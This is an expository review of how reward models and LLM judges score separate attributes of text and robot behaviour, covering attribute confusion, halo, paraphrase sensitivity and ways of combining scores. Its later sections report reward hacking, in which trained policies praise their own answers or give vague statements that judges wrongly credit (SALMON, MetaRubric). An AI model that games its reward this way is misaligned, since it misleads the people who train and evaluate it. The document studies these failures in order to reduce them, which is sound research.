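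People may also mix attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people tended to see longer chatbot responses as more factual, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful and creative. The associations were small, and longer responses may contain more facts. But a reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward length or headings for their own sake.

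### Editing one attribute at a time

A more direct test is to edit a text so that only one attribute changes, then compare its scores before and after. If the edit adds spelling mistakes, the score for grammar should fall and the score for informativeness should stay the same. Because the test compares two versions of the same text, any tendency for well-written texts to be more informative doesn't affect the result.

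This test can reveal problems that agreement with human labels does not show. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scorers blind to the quality being tested could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, applied both tests to LLM judges of natural language generation (NLG). When GPT-3.5 rated summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency, most correlations between these attributes were much higher than in human ratings. Its ratings for one attribute also sometimes matched human ratings of a different attribute better than human ratings of the same one. GPT-4 agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did, with an average correlation of 0.63 against 0.52, but it seemed to confuse the attributes more.

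Vague criteria could have caused the confusion, so Hu and colleagues read about 300 papers and wrote clearer definitions of 11 attributes. They arranged these in a tree because some attributes include others. For example, readability includes coherence, so an incoherent text should score lower on both.

Each attribute had definitions at five levels of detail. The shortest definition of fluency was "It measures whether the target is fluent." Longer versions mentioned grammar and repetition, and one described what each score from 1 to 5 meant.

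The researchers then made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts. Simple rules produced four kinds, and GPT-4 produced the others from hand-written examples. Forty annotators checked a sample. When they used the most detailed definitions, their judgements of which attributes an edit should affect matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell after four of the edits, using the detailed definitions.

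| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score that GPT-3.5 gave by 2.78 points, although they have nothing to do with grammar. Other scores barely changed when they should have. Swapping sentences had little effect on coherence, and deleting one had little effect on informativeness. But adding details that the source didn't support mainly affected the relevant score, lowering non-hallucination by 2.17 points and fluency by only 0.27.

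GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended changes but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically to evaluate text, did worst on both.

GPT-3.5's scores changed in much the same way after an edit whether the definition was detailed or brief, so the model may rely mostly on the attribute's name. However, shorter definitions made its scores for different attributes more alike. GPT-3.5 still overreacted to grammar and contradictions when Hu and colleagues left the criterion empty, which suggests that it does so when judging any text.

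GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now, but a later study supports the same conclusion. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found correlations above 0.93 between most criteria when popular judges scored answers on Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark. Legitimate overlap between the criteria is unlikely to explain correlations this high, though only a comparison with human ratings of the same answers could show how much comes from the judges confusing one criterion with another.

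Feuer and colleagues also examined whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) fits a regression that predicts the verdict from those scores. The regression explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A judge can therefore give nearly the same score on every criterion and still base its verdict largely on something else.

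### Halo in essay scoring

Education researchers have long studied a similar problem in human examiners, called halo, in which one general impression influences separate ratings. For example, an examiner who likes an essay's argument may also mark its grammar generously.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 LLM judges, having registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, with separate marks for five competencies. All but one also scored 1,400 English essays. The halo calculation has three steps:

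1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the competency.
2. Subtract the prediction from the mark, and standardise what is left (the residual).
3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for each pair of competencies, and average these correlations.

Including essay quality in the prediction removes much of the legitimate correlation, because the model already predicts high scores on every competency for a good essay. Halo appears when a judge who marks an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tends to mark its argument higher than predicted.

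On the Portuguese essays, the judges' halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The human baseline came from trained raters of two sets of English essays. Their halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, with a pooled value of 0.148. The judges' average was 0.116 above the pooled value, just over the registered margin of 0.10.

The comparison had a serious weakness, because the judges and the human raters had marked different essays, in different languages, on different competencies. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same two sets of English essays as the human raters, on the same traits, and fitted one statistical model to all the marks in each set.

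| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli's second comparison reversed the first result: most judges showed less halo than either human rater. But the human raters' halo figures also rose, from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, only because the statistical model now included the judges' marks. Halo values from different studies are therefore not comparable. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the first result, and considers it unresolved whether LLM judges show more halo than trained people.

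The result matters for reward models however the question is settled. If trained examiners show this much halo, human attribute labels probably do too, and a reward model trained on those labels can learn it.

### Paraphrases and changed definitions

A score should change with the description only if the meaning has changed. "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" mean the same thing, so the score should be the same for both. But if a developer first defines fluency as "grammatical" and later as "grammatical and not repetitive", a repetitive text should score lower under the new definition.

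Shortening a description or adding an example is harder to classify, because it may keep the same attribute but change what counts as a 3 or a 4. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) tests judges only with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. It treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how paraphrasing an instruction affects 25 LLM judges. A judge may change its answer even when the prompt is identical, so each judge received two wordings of an instruction, twice each. The loss from rewording is the agreement between repeats of one wording minus the agreement between the two wordings. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the wording was repeated and 79.2% when it changed, a loss of 20.6 percentage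 points. The table gives the average losses.

| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude cases in which a judge repeated its own answer less than 90% of the time, because an inconsistent judge's agreement starts lower and has less room to fall.

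Coherence did worst partly because it had five possible answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points, though it was still the largest. Most ratings that disagreed on the full scale differed by only one point, so rewording probably changes exact ratings more than the order of the summaries.

The researchers checked that paired wordings allowed the same answers and didn't reverse the question. Nobody independently confirmed that the paired wordings meant the same thing, so some of the loss may come from small differences in meaning.

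A paraphrase can also change how judges rank by strictness. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese marking instructions, the new ranking of 11 judges had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the original, equivalent to about three of the 55 pairs of judges changing order. In English, tau was 0.56, or about 12 pairs. Asking for one overall mark instead of five competency marks, a larger change than rewording, shifted judges' strictness on the same Portuguese essays by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks.

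More detailed instructions can also make judges stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that detailed prompts made judges 28.9 percentage points less lenient when deciding whether answers were accurate, although design choices rarely affected overall accuracy. This is compatible with the small effect of detail in Hu and colleagues' tests, which measured how much an edit changed a score. If a judge became equally strict about the original and edited versions, that change would stay the same.

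Scored examples had mixed effects in the same 2024 study. With one example, GPT-3.5's average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.52 to 0.37, and with five it was 0.49. When GPT-3.5 gave a score without analysing the text first, five examples raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.46.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that its judge, Qwen2.5-7B, often kept its verdict when a criterion was negated, even though negation clearly changes the criterion's meaning. The judge had a similar problem when the criterion stayed the same and the response changed. In 493 pairs of responses, one written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of pairs. Negation alone therefore can't explain why the verdict so often stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B is a fairly small model, and some of the test pairs may have been faulty.

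The same study trained a classifier that predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance from the text of the criterion, without the response. This could be a sign of bias, but it could also happen because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

### Evidence from trained reward models

The results for Prometheus and the overlap between UniEval's relevance and coherence scorers suggest that a model trained specifically to score text can still confuse one attribute with another.

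In reward models with a separate output for each attribute, confusion can arise from the vector that the outputs share. Each score is $r_k = w_k \cdot f$, where $f$ is the vector for the response and $w_k$ holds the weights for attribute $k$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $f$ across responses, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j) = w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_j$$

Suppose $f$ has two uncorrelated entries, one for overall quality with a variance of 9 and one for style with a variance of 1. Let the weights be (1, 1) for one attribute and (1, −1) for another. The covariance of the two scores is 9 − 1 = 8, and each score has a variance of 10, so their correlation is 0.8. The two sets of weights are at right angles, but the scores are similar because quality varies much more than style.

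Most direct measurements of how rewording a description affects a trained reward model's scores come from robotics. Results for LLM judges may not transfer directly to reward models. A tiny change can move a judge limited to whole numbers from 3 to 4, but it can't cause that jump in a reward model that returns a continuous score. However, Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the constant added to all scores under a given description, so two synonyms could produce the same ranking with very different scores.

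A test of rewording should compare the model's rankings for synonyms with its rankings for different attributes. Suppose the model's rankings of a set of robot runs for "speed" and "fast" have a correlation of 0.90, and its rankings of the same runs for "speed" and "smoothness" have a correlation of 0.88. If human labels for speed and smoothness are much less related, the model barely distinguishes a synonym from a different attribute.

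### What reduces the problem

Some direct evidence supports scoring each attribute in a separate call. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. The test was not registered in advance. One possible reason for the drop is that, when one answer contains several scores, earlier scores influence later ones. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the order of the attributes shifted the scores.

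Hu and colleagues gave their judges one criterion at a time and the judges still confused criteria, so separate calls can't remove all confusion. A language-conditioned reward model that takes one description per pass also scores each attribute separately, so any remaining confusion has to come from its training or the description it is given.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call also doesn't guarantee that judges will agree with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested recent models on nine sets of human judgements, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric. In both cases, the judges agreed with one another more than with human labels on criteria with several levels. On essays by English learners, scored one criterion at a time, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human labels, on a scale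 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Noise in the human labels could explain some of this gap, but a second LLM judge is a weak check for attribute confusion.

Clearer definitions helped only a little in the 2024 experiments. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. Asking it to list relevant problems first, or to check its own evaluation, didn't help consistently either.

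Fixing the definition can make scores more stable. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts a rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusts the distribution of the scores. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the rubric, and tended to shift more for methods that used the rubric's text more directly. A fixed specification can still give stable scores for the wrong attribute.

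Targeted counterexamples, such as the fluent but irrelevant Summary E, address confusion in the training data. Developers could also turn edits into attribute-labelled comparisons. For example, they could label the original text as better than a misspelled copy on grammaticality but tied with it on informativeness. The tie matters because a label for grammaticality alone doesn't penalise the model for also lowering the copy's informativeness score.

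The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Preference-reversal pairs greatly improved how reward models used their descriptions, but Hu and colleagues used their edits only for testing. The edits for different attributes would have to differ clearly, unlike those for coherence and relevance in UniEval's training. Developers would also need to test the model on kinds of edit left out of training, because a model trained on spelling mistakes may learn that they don't affect informativeness but still lower that score for a wrong verb form.

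## Training a policy on attribute scores

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from comparisons of trajectories that were collected before the reward model was tested. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy keeps changing its behaviour to get higher scores, so it tends to find trajectories that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking or exploitation.

### Why a rare error can become common

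Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's responses praises itself, and the reward model gives these responses far too high a score. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs contain one, so the error barely affects the model's test accuracy. But if a developer samples 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them praises itself is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

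and a self-praising response will probably win. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection repeatedly and increases the probability of whatever scored well, so a habit that began in 0.1% of responses can spread to most of them.

Scoring several attributes gives some protection. If a trick raises only the clarity score, a reward that averages ten attributes rises by only a tenth as much. But one network often computes all ten scores, and if it has attribute confusion, a trick that makes a response look better overall can raise every score.

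A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is usually a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how much the new policy's response probabilities differ from the starting policy's. It slows real improvement as well as exploitation, because it depends only on the size of the change.

### How a weighted sum can hide a failure

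Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a single reward. The simplest way to get one from several attributes is a weighted sum:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_k w_k\, r(\tau, l_k)$$

Suppose a robot puts glasses away in two ways, and a reward model scores both runs for three attributes. The developer subtracts a reference run's score for each attribute to remove the arbitrary constant in that attribute's scores, so 0 means "the same as the reference".

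| Run | Speed | Tidiness | Carefulness | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rushed | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

With equal weights, the rushed run gets the higher reward, so a policy trained on the sum would learn to rush. The rushed run's carefulness score of −2.0 means a judge would consider the reference run more careful about 88% of the time, but you can't tell this from the sum.

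Doubling the weight on carefulness changes the sums to 2.0 for the steady run and 0 for the rushed one. This solves the problem for these two runs but not for every run the policy might try. If the policy finds a way to raise the rushed run's speed score from 3.0 to 5.1, its sum becomes 2.1, which is again higher than the steady run's. If speed scores have no upper limit, a high enough one can compensate for any carelessness.

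Using the lowest score as the reward prevents this, but it doesn't reward the policy for improving anything except its worst attribute. It also makes the reward depend heavily on errors in one score. Adding the logarithms of the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do for language models, is a compromise. The sum is −1.42 for the steady run and −2.49 for the rushed run. Even an infinite speed score would raise the rushed run only to −2.44, because its probability of beating the reference on speed is already 95%.

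A developer can also keep the scores separate. In Freeform Preference Learning, the policy receives each score as its own input, and the user sets a target for each.

### Sparrow and its 23 rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that was one of the first to be trained on separate scores for written rules. Sparrow answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. Its 23 rules include "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice.

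#### The rule model

One model scores all the rules. Its input is the dialogue, followed by a question about whether Sparrow followed a particular rule, which is quoted in the question. The model is a version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, trained to answer "Yes" or "No" in agreement with human labels. The probability of "Yes" is the score for that rule. Because the dialogue comes before the rule, the system can process the dialogue once and reuse the result for every rule, but the rule can't affect how the dialogue is processed.

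The researchers showed each participant one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The participant then rated whether Sparrow had done so, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded "unsure" ratings and grouped the rest into two categories. They collected 14,576 dialogues this way, and also used ratings of ordinary conversations. The number of ratings per rule ranged from 284 for the rule against sexually aggressive statements to 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

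Participants who tried to elicit violations of one specific rule found violations that people rarely found otherwise. For example, participants who were asked to elicit any kind of harm seldom tried to get financial advice, although their instructions listed it. Raters also agreed more when questions were narrow. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.53 for whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 for whether it was harmful in general. But the general question was still useful, because at least 19 dialogues contained harms that no specific rule covered.

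#### One rule model against one general classifier

Glaese and colleagues compared the rule model with a classifier that was not given the rules and predicted only whether a dialogue broke any of them. For the rule model's prediction, they scored the dialogue against every rule and took the highest probability of a violation. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dialogue with a violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without.

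| Training data | Rule model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All training dialogues | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of them | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage came from reading the rules. Both models learned from the same ratings, but the rule model's labels specified which rule each dialogue had broken, while the classifier's labels showed only whether any rule had been broken. A model with a separate output for each rule, or a separate model per rule, could have used the more detailed labels without reading the rules, but the experiment included neither. The test set was also small, at about 160 dialogues.

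Sparrow doesn't provide evidence about held-out attributes either. The researchers split their data by dialogue, not by rule, so the test dialogues covered rules that the model had seen in training. Holding out "no insults" would also require removing similar rules, such as "no hate or harassment", from training.

#### The reward

For a response $s$ in a conversation $c$, Sparrow's reward is

$$R(s \mid c) = \tilde R_{\text{pr}}(s \mid c) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde R_{\text{rule}_i}(s \mid c) - \big(\beta T + \gamma\, \mathbb{1}_{\text{invalid}}\big)$$

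The first term comes from preference models trained on people's choices between whole responses. The second is the average of the rule scores. The last subtracts a small amount for each of the response's $T$ tokens and a large amount if the format is invalid. A tilde marks a score standardised with a running mean and standard deviation.

Averaging the rule scores makes the penalty for breaking any one rule fairly small. Suppose 2% of responses break a rule, and its scores are always close to 0 or 1. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.14$, so breaking the rule lowers the standardised score by about 1/0.14, or 7.1. Averaging over 23 rules reduces this penalty to 0.31. A response that breaks the rule therefore gets a higher reward if it also gains more than 0.31 standard deviations on general preference. For a rule that 30% of responses break, the penalty is only about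 0.09.

Sparrow combines the scores differently in a second stage, when it answers a user's question. It writes eight candidate answers and shows the one with the highest combined score, which is a preference score between 0 and 1 multiplied by the geometric mean of the rule scores. A single clear violation lowers the geometric mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, if one rule score is 0.02 and the other 22 are 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.83 and the ordinary average is 0.94.

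#### The effect on violations

People who tried to make the final system break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. This is better evidence of how well it follows the rules than a high score from the rule model, because the policy was trained to score well on that model and might have learned to exploit it. In a comparison of simpler versions, training on preference alone made responses more popular but increased violations. Adding either the rule reward or adversarial conversations to the training reduced violations, and using both worked best.

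Training reduced violations of some rules but not of those on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues offer three possible reasons: they had collected less data for these rules, web searches returned convincing support for bad answers, and many of the people who chose between responses had never worked with the rules. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the medical rule had 1,168 ratings, more than the 1,013 for the financial rule, which isn't among the failures.

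Scores for individual responses also miss problems that appear only across many responses. Sparrow has a rule against stereotypes, but reinforcement learning raised its average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10 on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no overall lean towards stereotypes. Much of the increase seems to come from the trained policy saying less often that it doesn't know.

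### SALMON and principles added during training

If a policy exploits a reward model, developers can collect new labels on the policy's latest behaviour and retrain the reward model. Teams at Anthropic and Meta did this weekly. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried the easier remedy of keeping the reward model and changing the description it reads.

#### Synthetic preferences

The starting point was a language model based on LLaMA-2-70b. It wrote two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts, then judged which was better under a written principle. The strength of its preference was the difference between its log-probabilities of answering "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of presenting the responses. The principles covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

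Each principle also had a negative version. A training example for the reward model combined a prompt, two responses and a random selection of principles, some of them negated. The principle that most strongly favoured one response decided the label. For example, if conciseness favours response A by 1.5 and honesty favours response B by 0.4, the label is A. If conciseness is replaced by its negative version, the 1.5 counts for B, so the label is B. The same two responses can therefore have opposite labels, as in a preference-reversal pair.

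This way of labelling has two weaknesses. A label of A leaves out the fact that honesty favoured B, so the model learns to let one strong preference override the others. Some negative principles are also not true opposites of the positive ones. The negative version of "Concise" asks for a response that avoids addressing the task, which is evasiveness rather than wordiness.

The reward model also used human labels. Before the synthetic data, it trained on 160,000 human preferences that Anthropic had published and 160,000 preferences from a Stanford data set.

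#### The exploits

During reinforcement learning, the reward model received three randomly chosen principles for each prompt. In preliminary runs, Sun and colleagues noticed that the policy seemed to earn undeserved reward by giving general advice instead of a concrete solution, praising its own answers, and adding unnecessary teaching, such as a second worked example after solving a maths problem. They wrote a new principle against each habit, such as that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response, and added these to the reward model's input without collecting labels or retraining the reward model.

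They also tested the reward model directly. They took pairs from Anthropic's test set for helpfulness and added a passage claiming that a response was helpful, accurate, safe and detailed. Judging by the accuracy figures, they added the passage to the worse response. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each scorer chose the better response.

| Scorer | Original pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
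|---|---|---|
| Reward model before the synthetic data, no principles | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Final reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| Final reward model, harmlessness principles | 59.2 | 15.0 |
| Final reward model, principles added against exploits | 69.8 | 89.8 |
| Original language model, asked which response is more helpful | 68.4 | 20.0 |

Under the helpfulness principles, a few sentences of self-praise reduced accuracy from 72.1% to 17.3%. A developer who tested only the original pairs would have missed this weakness. The reward model was much less vulnerable before it trained on the synthetic data. Self-praise also easily fooled the language model that labelled those data, so the reward model may have learned the weakness from the labels.

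The 89.8% accuracy is 20 points higher than on the original pairs, but adding a misleading passage can't make it easier to judge which response is more helpful. The model seems to have detected the self-praise and marked that response down, which gave the right answer whenever the passage was on the worse response. The result shows that the model can recognise self-praise when a principle forbids it, but not that its judgements of helpfulness became more reliable.

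#### Transfer or influence

The self-praise test is some evidence of transfer to a new description. Sun and colleagues wrote the prohibition after seeing the policy's behaviour, and the scores changed sharply when they added it. One of the helpfulness principles already called for straightforward, on-point responses, but the model still gave higher scores to self-praise under it, so the prohibition must have had an additional effect.

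The result is weaker evidence that the attribute was held out, because a training principle, in its positive or negative version, may already have covered comments about the response itself. The test also used the same passage every time, which is easier to detect than the varied forms of self-praise a policy might produce. The researchers never asked the original language model to apply the prohibition, so reward training may have added nothing.

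The evidence that attribute scores influence the policy is more direct, but it mostly concerns broad qualities. Sun and colleagues trained three versions of LLaMA-2-70b, each under different principles, for 20 to 50 steps and tested them on multiple-choice questions.

| Questions about | Before training | Helpfulness principles | Harmlessness principles | Honesty principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
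| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Harmlessness | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Honesty | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Each set of principles improved accuracy on the matching questions, but only by two or three points. The honesty principles raised the helpfulness result as much as the helpfulness principles did, so the effects weren't entirely specific.

Sun and colleagues describe the added principles as markedly effective against the three exploits. Writing a prohibition is quicker than collecting a new data set, but someone must first notice the exploit and describe it, and the policy may then learn another exploit.

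### Rubrics and credit for missing content

By 2026, many developers were training language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. An LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. The three studies in the rest of this section use LLM judges, not reward models trained on attribute labels. Both methods have to combine many scores, but an LLM judge's errors may differ from those of a trained reward model.

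Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give a clear example of policies exploiting their judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions from HealthBench, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-5.4-mini in another. They then scored the policies on separate questions with three stronger judges, and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell.

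On individual criteria, the training judges often gave credit for content that wasn't in the response. In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the chatbot to ask where the patient lived. The chatbot said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

#### Deleting the evidence

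To measure how often this happens, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 write two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. One version removed everything needed to meet the criterion but kept the general statements, and the other removed the general statements but kept the required content. The training judges then scored both versions. The table shows how many criteria they still marked as met.

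| Judge | Required content deleted | General statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that relied on the required content would score close to 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. Deleting that content reduced credit more than deleting general statements did, particularly for GPT-5.4-mini, but most of the credit remained. Some of the remaining credit could be legitimate if GPT-5.5 failed to remove everything relevant, but that would explain the result only if it happened in most responses.

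Even one wrong verdict can change what the policy learns. Training here uses GRPO, as it did for RewardAnything, so what matters is how a response's reward compares with the average for responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but 0.2 of the 0.6 was for something the response didn't contain. The average is 0.55, so training makes that response more likely. With the error corrected, its reward is 0.4 and the average is 0.5, so training makes it less likely.

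The same test would work for a trained reward model. A developer could edit a robot video to remove the moment when a plate lands, then check whether the gentleness score becomes less certain or stays just as high.

#### Three scores for each criterion

Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion, for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three:

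$$\rho_k = \min\big(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}}\big)$$

A response that omits the content should now score low even if the judge is too quick to count criteria as satisfied. The method also revises unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds the policy often fails. Another part of the reward comes from a small language model that answers factual questions using only the response.

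With Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 13.02 for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.56 for GRPO with an ordinary judge. Removing the content and evidence checks lowered the full method's score by 1.22 points. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, Qwen3-8B reached 76.8% accuracy with the full method and 70.0% with ordinary GRPO. DAPO, another reinforcement learning method, reached 76.6%, so much of the gain over GRPO may be possible without changing how the judge gives credit. Each result comes from a single training run.

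The revised criteria were of little use by themselves. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-4B on the final rubric from the start, the model scored 9.04, below the 10.56 from ordinary GRPO. They suggest that the benefit comes partly from adapting the rubric to the policy's errors as they change. If so, a description that corrects one policy's behaviour may not be better in general.

### A reward that rose and then fell

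A fall in the training reward is different from exploitation. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct using 402 prompts with complicated instructions, a fifth of which they kept for validation. Experts wrote about seven yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Gemini 3 Flash judged each criterion in a separate call, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

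The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. Unstable training could cause such a fall, so the fall alone isn't evidence that the policy had learned to fool the judge. A policy exploiting the judge would normally keep its training score high while a separate measure of quality got worse, as in Fan and Yoon's runs.

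On the 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25 of 50. The researchers picked this step because it scored highest of the ten tested on the same prompts, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. The number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. This count is useful alongside the average because a response that fails one of seven equally weighted criteria still scores 0.86, however serious the failure.

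Rao and Callison-Burch also checked whether the gain depended on the judge. They generated new responses from the initial and step-25 policies and had GPT-5.4-mini score them. The gain was smaller, at 0.023, and could easily have been due to chance. Both the responses and the judge had changed, so the check can't show how much of the original gain was specific to Gemini.

### Combining verdicts by difficulty

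Two responses can have the same total but meet different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the total with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats each criterion as an exam question and estimates one overall quality, $z$, from the pattern of passes and failures. The probability that response $i$ meets criterion $j$ is

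$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j (z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ says how sharply the chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the verdicts, given an initial assumption that quality has a normal distribution centred on zero.

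Suppose a rubric has an easy criterion with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2. Both have discrimination 1, and the initial distribution has variance 1.

| Response | Easy criterion | Hard criterion | Share of points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Not met | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| B | Not met | Met | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Response B gets the higher reward because meeting the hard criterion is stronger evidence of quality. That makes sense if both criteria measure the same thing, but if the easy criterion is "doesn't recommend a dangerous dose", most people would prefer Response A. The method measures how strongly a verdict indicates quality, not how much the criterion matters, so it can hide a serious failure that the rubric's weights would have penalised.

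Yazdani and colleagues state that this approach assumes a better response is more likely to meet every criterion. The assumption often fails for speed and carefulness, because a faster robot may be less careful. They suggest that a version with several kinds of quality could handle such trade-offs.

The score was the percentage of criteria that the trained policy met, as judged by GPT-5.5 and averaged over four data sets. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO with ordinary point totals. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had one training run, so the evidence that the method produces better policies is limited.

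The saving in computation is clearer. The estimated difficulties show which criteria would be most informative about the current responses, so the judge can skip the rest. Judging half the criteria kept the average score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them. It also made each training step 23.5% to 28.7% faster on the two data sets where the researchers measured speed.

Better ways of combining verdicts may not help when the verdicts are wrong. Yazdani and colleagues introduced errors into some verdicts and measured how well each method preserved the original training signal. Their method did better than a simple count of criteria met when the errors affected only some of the criteria, but worse when the judge was too lenient in a way that depended on the length of the response. A policy could exploit the length-dependent error by changing how much it writes.
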